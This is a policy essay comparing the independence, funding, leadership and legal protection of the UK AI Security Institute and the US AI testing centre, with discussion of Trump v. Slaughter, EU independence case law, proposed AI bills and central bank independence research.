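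This seems at odds with the theory of capture, in which a firm pays its supervisor to stay silent. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted good public testing, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer the centre as the tester. The alternative in the summer of 2026 was a process under security officials, who might judge a model risky and delay its release. The companies had worked with the centre since the Biden years and knew what to expect.

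Their support complicates the idea that the industry had the centre silenced, though it doesn't show that the centre was lenient. According to the available reporting, the push to stop publication came from officials who wanted security agencies to have more say. Some people close to the technology industry did resist testing itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

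### How much money does each body have?

Published funding figures for the American centre differ mainly in what they include. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, but this covers only the regular allocation. In July, Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The centre is spending a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology over two years, and Transformer's total includes half of it. By Transformer's count, the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

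The two comparisons give similar annual figures for the British institute, $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million). The loan matters to the American centre, but it is a poor basis for hiring people whose work will take longer than two years.

British funding may now rise. The government's November 2026 Budget committed another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review, according to 10 Downing Street. The announcement does not divide the sum between those purposes, so the institute may receive only part of it.

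### The British institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which in 2023 described itself as "a start-up inside government" with a mission from the prime minister. It hired people from AI companies and from elsewhere. Jade Leung, who later became the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that a public tester was needed because companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some threats to national security. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework."

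No statute created the UK institute or defined its job. Parliament had no vote when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it and narrowed its focus in February 2025. The government informed members on 24 February through a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Kyle also sent a letter for the libraries of both Houses and promised to keep them up to date.

The new remit was broader than the word "security" might suggest. Kyle, the minister, wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. This left the institute free to study whether humans could lose control of AI, the subject of its most prominent warning the following year, but that freedom depended on how one minister described its job.

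#### A new home in July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and almost immediately broke up DSIT, the institute's parent ministry. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from 22 July, reported that the institute was moving to the Cabinet Office. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release from two days later, placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions are compatible because the new office contains both Number 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, an outdated notice on the institute's website still placed it within DSIT.

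The institute now belongs to the part of government that serves the prime minister directly. It sits beside a new AI Taskforce, which has the very different purpose of using AI to transform public services and promote growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and also speaks for the government about the institute's tests. DSIT had the same mix of duties, so the move did not create this conflict, but it did bring the conflict closer to the prime minister.

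The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the whole reorganisation was a mistake. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that such changes take a great deal of time and money, and that the AI minister now had responsibilities in two departments instead of the backing of a single united one. Dunlop was writing about the whole ministry, so the criticism may apply less to a testing team with its own staff and a direct line to Number 10.

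#### Testers and advisers

The institute's leaders have moved in and out of the prime minister's circle for years. In August 2025 Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser and was to split her time between that role and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). As adviser, she was to help Britain "unlock the benefits" of AI and prepare for its effects.

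Oliver Ilott, the founding director of the UK's AI Security Institute, was promoted to a senior post in DSIT in 2025. An interim director who had worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 the institute announced Henry de Zoete as its director and Nate Burnikell as its chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

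De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024 and had led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had also been a Conservative minister's special adviser and the digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the EU. A Labour government nevertheless brought him back as a part-time civil service adviser in March 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*).

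Two governing parties have trusted the institute's head, which is a good sign for the institute's survival. He comes from political advising and depends on good relations with people in that field. These close ties help the institute get its findings to the prime minister quickly, but they may also make it harder for its leaders to publish something the prime minister would rather keep quiet.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

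The clearest sign of the institute's standing is a four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. They told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. They said it was highly uncertain how far it would go, but that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

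They also said that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

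The institute's test results supported a warning about how fast AI was improving. It had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to less than five months for newer models, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster.

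Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on the Monday, and the government published it the same afternoon. Few testing bodies could expect such a quick response. But the warning was useful to the prime minister, which weakens the letter as evidence of the institute's independence. At the same hearing he called for an international agreement on AI, which he wants to make the centrepiece of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He had also asked the institute to publish the letter, so the episode doesn't show whether it could have done so against his wishes.

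A better test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers, and there are some mild examples. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in September 2026 the institute published a letter stating that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. This was awkward for a government that wanted to lead the world in testing such models.

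The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests and found that safeguards could be bypassed in every system it had examined. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, put the improvement in safeguards first. For one kind of attack, the time testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The release also reported the remaining vulnerabilities, so the ministry did not suppress the finding.

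The release also stated that the trends report was not meant to recommend policy. The institute may now find it harder to avoid doing so. Burnham has announced that it will publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss, and proposing standards requires taking positions that a body can avoid if it only reports test results.

### The two bodies, lever by lever

The table below compares the two bodies on each of the five levers. "Reportedly" marks claims that depend on unnamed sources.

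| Lever | United States: CAISSI | United Kingdom: UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | One director lasted four days in April 2026 and the next lasted three months; NIST's head is acting director | An interim director from 2025 and a permanent one from August 2026; no known dismissal |
| Money | $10m a year, plus about $5m a year from a two-year loan | About $80m to $90m a year; possibly part of a further £500m |
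| Instructions and remit | New names in 2025 and 2026; White House reportedly asked officials to report to it informally | New name and narrower focus in 2025 by ministerial announcement; moved to the prime minister's office in July 2026 |
| Information and staff | Companies give access voluntarily; Christiano is now only an adviser | Companies give access voluntarily; more than three times the American staff |
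| Publication | Reports stopped in June 2026, reportedly on White House officials' instructions | Research still appearing in late October 2026; letter to the prime minister published in November |

In 2026 both institutes moved closer to their head of government. Britain announced its move in a fact sheet and a press release. In the United States the public learned of the move from anonymous officials, and the arrangement was reportedly informal. Being closer to the head of government does not have a fixed effect, since the British institute kept publishing after its move and the American centre had fallen silent before its reported one. Openness matters in practice because a British MP who dislikes the new arrangement knows which minister to question, while an American senator would first have to find out what the arrangement is.

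According to the introduction to his *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano led the American centre's safety work from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety and security committee. He has been unusually outspoken about the dangers of AI, so there is little reason to suspect him of leniency. But a centre that keeps departing senior scientists on as advisers will depend more on people with duties elsewhere.

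### Why did they fare so differently?

Money is the most visible difference. A larger budget pays for more scientists, who find more problems and improve the institute's reputation. But funding cannot explain the halt in publication, because an American centre with $90 million and no legal protection would have been just as exposed to the order to stop. The British budget is also partly a result of political support, so the two are difficult to treat as separate causes.

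The British institute has a strong technical reputation, with some evidence for it beyond newspaper profiles. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This reflects public credit more than skill, because the American centre may have passed on findings that the companies kept private. Transformer also reports that many people think the centre has some of the best technical talent in Washington, and AI developers have praised its work. A good reputation may be necessary for a body like this, but it did not stop the White House from sidelining the American centre.

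Where the companies are based might explain the rest. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. An alarming report about an American model could hurt a national champion. Britain has fewer such worries because it has no major frontier developer of its own (Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned). However, British ministers still want investment from AI companies.

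The timing does not fit this explanation well. The companies were American in 2024, when the US institute published its tests, and still American in early 2026. The administration also did not consistently protect them. It put export controls on Anthropic's best models and delayed the release of one of OpenAI's, both much harsher measures than a critical report. National pride in the companies may have weakened the centre's position, but something else must have changed in the spring of 2026.

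On the evidence so far, the change was in who in the White House cared about testing. Models that could carry out serious cyberattacks had made evaluation a national security issue, and several powerful officials wanted to control it. The centre had no equally powerful backer. Around the time of the publication halt, the White House published a national security memo that discussed AI threats and mentioned security officials but not the centre.

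In Britain the same alarm strengthened the institute. Burnham now chairs a cabinet committee on AI and cites the institute's advice in public, whereas Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press. Senior political backing therefore looks like the most important difference, but that judgement rests on only two cases. In Britain, money, reputation, political support and the absence of a national champion all favoured the institute, so it is unclear how it would have done with only some of them.

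### What would survive a change of minister?

Political backing is the least durable of these advantages. Lynch and Corbett reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* that Burnham told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. His enthusiasm is real but only months old, and a successor who did not share it could dissolve the cabinet committee and move the institute again.

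The money would probably last somewhat longer, because British spending reviews set ministries' budgets for several years at a time. But the ministry holds the budget, so a new minister could shift part of it to cyber defence or AI adoption in public services without closing the institute.

Reputation belongs more to the institute and its staff than to any minister. It also makes interference riskier for a government, since companies, foreign governments and journalists would notice if the institute went quiet. The American experience suggests that a government may accept that risk. OpenAI defended the centre and members of Congress asked questions, but the reports had not resumed five months after they stopped. An institute can also lose its reputation if its best researchers leave or companies stop sharing new models.

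Britain has no leading AI company of its own, and a reshuffle would not change that. Ministers may therefore have less reason to hide bad news about American models, but an American president may be able to prevent British scientists from examining them. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Narayan announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

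The British institute kept working through a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026. But within eight months of the 2024 election a minister had changed its name and focus, and within weeks of taking office Burnham had abolished the ministry that housed it. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would give the American centre a firmer legal basis. The British institute's place in government still depends on ministerial decisions, which a later minister could reverse with an announcement.

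## How far can the law shield such a body from the elected government?

Legislators can make it much harder for a minister to rename, move or silence a public body. Over the past century they have developed a fairly standard set of protections for central banks, competition authorities and data protection offices, and most of those protections would suit an AI body too. But constitutions differ in how much protection they allow, and the limit in the United States changed sharply in June 2026.

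### Six legal tools

A founding statute names the body and sets out its job, so a government needs the legislature's agreement to abolish it or change that job. This protects the body's existence better than its judgement, because a law could create a permanent testing centre and still let a minister pick its director, rewrite its priorities every year and leave its reports unpublished.

The law can give the head of a body a fixed term, preferably one that doesn't match the electoral cycle. If several people run the body, the law can stagger their terms so that no government replaces them all at once. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms. A seat therefore normally comes free every two years, and a president gets two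 routine appointments in a four-year term.

A long term gives an official little independence if the government can end it at any time. For-cause removal protection limits dismissal to reasons set out in law. The usual American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which doesn't cover disagreeing with the president.

A ban on instructions forbids ministers from telling the body what to investigate or conclude, but it is hard to enforce because a minister can make a wish known privately. German competition law is less strict and lets the economics minister give the Federal Cartel Office general instructions, provided they are published in the official gazette. Under a similar American rule, whoever told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments in June 2026 would have had to do it openly.

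If the body has its own budget line, the legislature votes on its funding separately, and a minister can't quietly spend the money on something else. The Federal Reserve is even better protected because it funds itself with interest on government securities it owns.

A duty to publish replaces "may" with "must" in the statute. The duty also needs a deadline and a rule about who may redact dangerous details. Otherwise a government can comply while delaying publication for years and releasing only a few harmless pages.

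### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

In 1926 the US Supreme Court upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster, Frank Myers, although a statute required the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it ruled against a dismissal by President Franklin Roosevelt. He had removed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without giving any of the reasons that the law required. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was closer to legislating and judging than to executing the law, so Congress could protect its members from dismissal at will. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies with similar protection.

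The Court later narrowed this exception, refusing in 2020 to apply it to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the bureau had a single director instead of a board (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and the majority counted all three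 as executive power.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong". In her dissent, she pointed out that the Constitution never mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Reserve's governors because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. A new AI agency would have no such history.

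### What can Congress still offer an AI body?

Legal protection depends mainly on what the body does. If it can block a model's release, fine a developer or write binding rules, the president will almost certainly be able to fire its leaders at will. A fixed term wouldn't prevent this, because the majority reads such terms as lasting only until the president decides to end them.

The law may allow more protection for a body that only tests models and reports its findings. The Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power, and it cited an older case that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. Congress could argue that a pure testing office has only investigative powers and can therefore be shielded from the president. It would have a stronger argument if the office reported to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office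 (GAO), whose head the president can't dismiss, does when it audits federal spending. But such an office would need the companies' consent or a congressional subpoena to examine a model. It would also depend on Congress for funding, and Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Under current American constitutional law, each power that lets a testing body act on its findings also makes it more likely that the president can remove the people who make those findings. This conflicts with the usual advice to give testers more power. Legal authority to demand access to models is probably an intermediate case, where it is uncertain whether the president could remove them.

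Congress may also have room to protect "inferior officers" from removal. These officers work under a superior, and a department head may appoint them. A CAISSI director chosen by the Commerce Secretary would probably be one. Before *Slaughter*, the Court twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some inferior officers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the *Slaughter* majority left their position unresolved. Congress could therefore try to protect the director, though a court might strike the protection down.

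Drafters need to plan for the possibility that the Court will find a removal protection unconstitutional. When it does, it normally deletes the protection and keeps the rest of the statute. Suppose Congress gave an AI regulator sweeping powers only because its head would be independent. Without the protection, the president would control those powers. A clause could cancel the strongest of them if the protection is struck down, though this might leave nobody able to stop a dangerous release.

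The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can also require Senate confirmation of the head, a quorum before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority, so that the president's party needs a vote from the other side. These rules can stop a commission from punishing a company the president dislikes, but they can't make it investigate one he favours. A president who wanted an AI commission to do nothing could dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum.

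A duty to publish deals with inaction more directly. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, and a rule requiring a testing body to send its results to Congress within, say, 60 days would be fairly easy to write. This looks like the most useful tool still available in the United States for such a body.

### The American bills of 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the bill that has gone furthest towards writing CAISSI into law, uses almost none of these tools. It would establish the centre by statute within NIST, where it already sits. In late June the House Science Committee sent the bill to the full House by 29 votes to 0. Under the text of 16 June, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The bill authorises spending of $20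 million a year but does not itself provide the money. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

Under the bill, the director "may" release an evaluation. Information that a developer gives the centre would stay secret unless the developer agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. A company might argue that these restrictions cover the results of tests on its model. The bill would also entitle the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would help prevent officials from making decisions about a model without hearing from the people who tested it.

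Transformer argues that a statute would help protect the centre from political influence and a hostile administration. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not have stopped the administration from dismissing Collin Burns after four days and halting the reports in 2026.

Some lawmakers would go further and take the centre out of NIST. The bill allows the Commerce Secretary to study turning it into a separate agency within the department, and Transformer reports private talks about moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. One reason for leaving Commerce is that the department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department already has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move could change which other aims compete with the testers' work, but it wouldn't make them independent, because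 a cabinet secretary who answers to the president would still be in charge.

The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have moved the centre out of NIST and had it license private organisations to check the largest developers. ArcaMax reports that the draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, after which the centre's powers would end. The Commerce Secretary would still have appointed the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

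In July the two representatives replaced the draft with the shorter FRONTIER Act, which doesn't mention the centre. It gives the licensing work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions, with no money, no special hiring powers and no Senate confirmation, although the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. The new official would have 180 days to write the main rules. An office that starts with no staff would have to rely on outsiders, and the ones who know the subject best are the companies.

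King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and likes the separation. He wants the existing centre to develop trusted methods of measurement while other officials license and enforce. After *Slaughter*, the separation also has a legal argument in its favour, because a centre without enforcement powers has a better claim to protection. Neither King nor the bill proposes such protection for the centre.

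The table shows who would be in charge under each of the main American proposals and what they could do about a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Director in NIST, appointed by the Commerce Secretary | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Director in the Commerce Department, appointed by the Secretary | Licenses the verifiers; developers need not follow their recommendations |
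| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can suspend a model for a limited time |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department writes the rules; National Security Agency reviews models | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations |
| Amodei's plan | Government, with testing by an agency or authorised private bodies | Government can block or reverse a release |

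*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Frontier models would have to pass tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on these grounds, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". OpenAI had published its blueprint for CAISSI eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) criticised OpenAI for describing the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which everything else would depend.

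Amodei's essay doesn't explain how the safeguards against favouritism would work, and the FAA is a limited guide. It is part of the Transportation Department, and its head has a five-year term but no protection from removal. After *Slaughter*, Congress couldn't give an AI agency with the power to block releases much more protection than that. The protection would have to come from narrow legal grounds for the agency's decisions, written reasons and review by the courts.

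David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected to any such agency. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues, and warned that models would wait for approval while China faced no such limits, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The bipartisan American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would limit the wait. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model. The deadline would give companies some certainty, but a government could let models through by leaving the reviewers short of staff.

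The ROOT CAUSE Act, a smaller proposal, would create a board to investigate serious cyber and AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no power to regulate, and its findings would not make anyone legally liable. Because it could only investigate, it comes closest to the kind of body the Court might let Congress protect, but the bill would put it inside the Department of Homeland Security.

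Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law that shields an AI body from this president would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

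### What does "complete independence" mean in Europe?

European law has moved in the opposite direction, at least for data protection. A 1995 EU directive required the national authorities that oversee personal data to act "with complete independence", and the Court of Justice explained what this meant in three cases.

Germany lost the first, C-518/07, in 2010. Its states supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies' use of data, and the government argued that this supervision only ensured that the authorities obeyed the law. The Court ruled that the authorities had to be free of any outside influence, direct or indirect. The mere risk of political influence was enough to breach this requirement, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please its supervisors.

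In 2012, in C-614/10, the Court ruled against Austria. Austrian law already banned instructions to the data protection commission, but the official who ran the commission's daily business worked for the Federal Chancellery, the chancellor's department, which also supplied its staff. The chancellor also had an unlimited right to information about the commission's work. The Court found that freedom from instructions wasn't enough in those conditions. It accepted that the commission's funding could be part of a ministry's budget, provided that this didn't compromise the commission's freedom to act.

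In case C-288/12, Hungary had replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority at the start of 2012, more than two years before the commissioner's six-year term was due to end. The Court held in 2014 that a country may redesign its authority but must let the head finish the term, unless a reason already in the law justifies removal. Otherwise any government could remove an awkward official by reorganising the office. Laws for AI bodies should also cover reorganisation, since the American centre has had three names and the British institute has had two parent departments.

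#### The AI Act asks for less

Neither UK AISI nor CAISSI would come close to meeting the data protection standard of independence. But the EU didn't apply that standard to most of its own AI authorities. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have enough money and skilled staff, but it does not mention complete independence. A government can argue that an agency close to ministers meets this test if nobody interferes in particular cases, and the Court of Justice may have to decide whether that is right.

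Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave supervision to two government agencies. The National Cybersecurity Agency supervises AI products on the market, and the Agency for Digital Italy oversees the bodies that certify them. The prime minister appoints the cybersecurity agency's head and can dismiss them. The data protection authority (the Garante) had told parliament that it already had the necessary independence and should have the role. Commenting on the draft in 2024, the European Commission told Italy that supervisors of high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice need the same independence as data protection authorities. Italy kept its two agencies and left the Garante's existing powers unchanged. A practical argument for this choice is that a cybersecurity agency has engineers, while a data protection office employs mostly lawyers. But an agency under the prime minister could end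 up judging AI systems that the government itself wants to use.

National authorities have little to do with frontier models, however. The Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The office has no legal identity, board or budget of its own. It is part of the directorate-general for digital policy, which also promotes Europe's AI industry. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government, so the office is well protected from such governments. It has no similar protection from the commissioners themselves, who also negotiate trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

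As a partial check, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Members must be independent of AI providers, may not take instructions from anyone, and must declare their interests publicly. These rules are stricter than those for the office, but the Commission chooses the members and can decide not to act on an alert. If the panel's alerts were automatically public, the Commission would at least have to explain why it ignored one.

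### Regulators separate from testers

Britain has no constitutional obstacle like the one in *Slaughter*. Parliament could give an AI body all six protections, but a later Parliament could repeal them by a simple majority.

In its November 2026 report *Guardrails for Growth*, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wants a new statutory regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could order independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

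According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australia's government announced a "new targeted regulator" for frontier AI companies on 10 November. The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the regulator technical advice, and companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. The announcement included no draft law and did not cover who would appoint the regulator's head or whether ministers could give the regulator orders.

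If testing and regulation are separate, companies may be more open with a tester that can't punish them, and anyone who wanted to suppress a finding would have to silence two organisations. But both organisations need experts from the same small pool, and the regulator depends on the tester's evidence. If Britain created a strongly protected regulator and left the institute inside the prime minister's office, a government could influence the regulator's decisions without pressuring it directly, by changing what the institute tests. For the committee's plan to work, the institute would also need some statutory protection, at least a guaranteed right to send its findings to the regulator without asking a minister first.

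### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

In his *Slaughter* opinion, Roberts made a serious democratic argument against independent agencies. Quoting an earlier judgment, he wrote that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". If the president controls the agencies, voters know whom to blame for the agencies' mistakes. He added that agencies free of the president often just become more obedient to Congress.

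The argument assumes that voters can see what happened. They couldn't in CAISSI's case, where the public account of who stopped the reports still depends on unnamed sources. If the tests are secret, a president can fully control a testing body without being answerable for it in practice. Even people who think elected leaders should control the body therefore have a reason to support a duty to publish.

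The German government made a similar argument in its data protection case, and the European judges rejected it, seeing no conflict between democracy and public authorities outside the ministerial chain of command. Parliament writes the law that the authority applies, parliament or the government can appoint its leaders, the authority can have a duty to report to parliament, and courts can review its decisions. This is a good answer for an authority that applies a reasonably clear law, but it is weaker if the law is so vague that the authority makes the important choices itself.

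Responsibility for UK monetary policy is clearly divided between ministers and the Bank of England. Ministers set the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank decides on the interest rate needed to meet it. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor must explain why in an open letter. The Commons committee's plan for AI would divide responsibility in the same way, but there is no official monthly figure for acceptable AI risk as there is for inflation.

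The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe precisely, as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. How many jobs or new medicines would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50 deaths is a political question, and the bill would leave much of it to private verifiers and an unelected Under Secretary. The earlier draft left it to CAISSI, the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

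Ministers could instead publish limits that testers can check, before anyone knows how the next model will perform. One limit might bar companies from releasing any model that enables untrained people to complete the main steps of making a dangerous virus. The testers would then decide whether a particular model does so. Their answer would depend partly on how many volunteers they recruit and how much help they give them, so they should explain these choices publicly. This division of roles is imperfect, but a minister who wanted to allow the release of a model that exceeded the limit would have to change the published limit and defend the change.

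Courts can check that a regulator stays within the law. The FRONTIER Act, for example, limits its emergency powers fairly carefully. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

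These checks mostly protect companies from too much regulation. A developer that can't release its model has lawyers and a strong reason to sue. If the Secretary wrongly decides to do nothing, the people in danger may never find out, and would struggle to show a court that the decision had harmed them. An official who expects to be sued only for blocking models will tend to clear them. A regulator should therefore have to give written reasons for clearing a model as well as for blocking one, and send them to a parliamentary committee, in private where the details are dangerous.

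Auditors can review decisions that nobody challenges. The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report every year on how independent the private verifiers are from the AI industry. The GAO could do the same for the government's own testers by examining a sample of past evaluations: whether the team ran the tests it had planned, whether anyone changed the conclusions, and how long the report waited for approval. If every critical report waited six months and every favourable one waited two weeks, auditors could notice the pattern without being better than the testers at judging models.

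Elected ministers may still want to overrule the experts in an emergency, for instance to keep a model available during a war. In extreme economic circumstances, British law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England orders on interest rates, but the Treasury has to put any such order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. A similar power over an AI regulator would let elected politicians make the final decision, but they would have to do so in public.

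## Do legally independent bodies behave more independently?

The head of a public body may be unwilling to publish bad news even when the law stops ministers from dismissing them. For more than thirty years, researchers have tested how much legal protection changes behaviour, first with central banks and later with regulators. The best evidence suggests a modest effect, which depends on how much a country's politicians respect the law in general. It also shows that politicians get around the protection, mostly by choosing who gets the top job.

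### Central banks

Economists first studied this question in central banks because governments have an obvious reason to interfere with them. Lower interest rates can make voters feel richer before an election, and the inflation comes later. Researchers can also compare inflation across countries as an outcome.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 features, each from 0 to 1. On the governor's term of office, for example, a law scores 1 if the term is longer than eight years and 0 if the governor serves at the appointer's discretion. Half the total weight goes to limits on the bank's lending to the government. The rest covers the governor's appointment and dismissal (20%), control over monetary policy (15%), and the priority the law gives to stable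 prices (15%).

Since politicians may ignore a law, the three economists also measured independence in practice, mainly by turnover, the average number of times a year that the governor changes. Governors who last less than four years, roughly an electoral cycle, are probably not very independent of the politicians who appoint them.

The legal score and the turnover rate were almost uncorrelated. Argentina's law scored 0.40 in the 1980s, well above Britain's 0.27 and Japan's 0.18. But Argentina changed its central bank governor about once a year and had some of the highest inflation in the world, while Japan had some of the lowest.

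To see which measure predicted inflation better, Cukierman and colleagues first converted each inflation rate π into

D = π / (1 + π),

which is the share of its value that money loses in a year. (If prices double, π is 1 and D is 0.5.) This stops a few extreme inflations from dominating the results. In the industrial countries, stronger laws went with lower inflation, and turnover predicted little because it was low nearly everywhere. In the developing countries, the law predicted nothing, but D was 0.028 higher for every extra 0.1 in turnover. By that estimate, a country that replaced its governor every two years instead of every five might have inflation of 29% instead of 16%.

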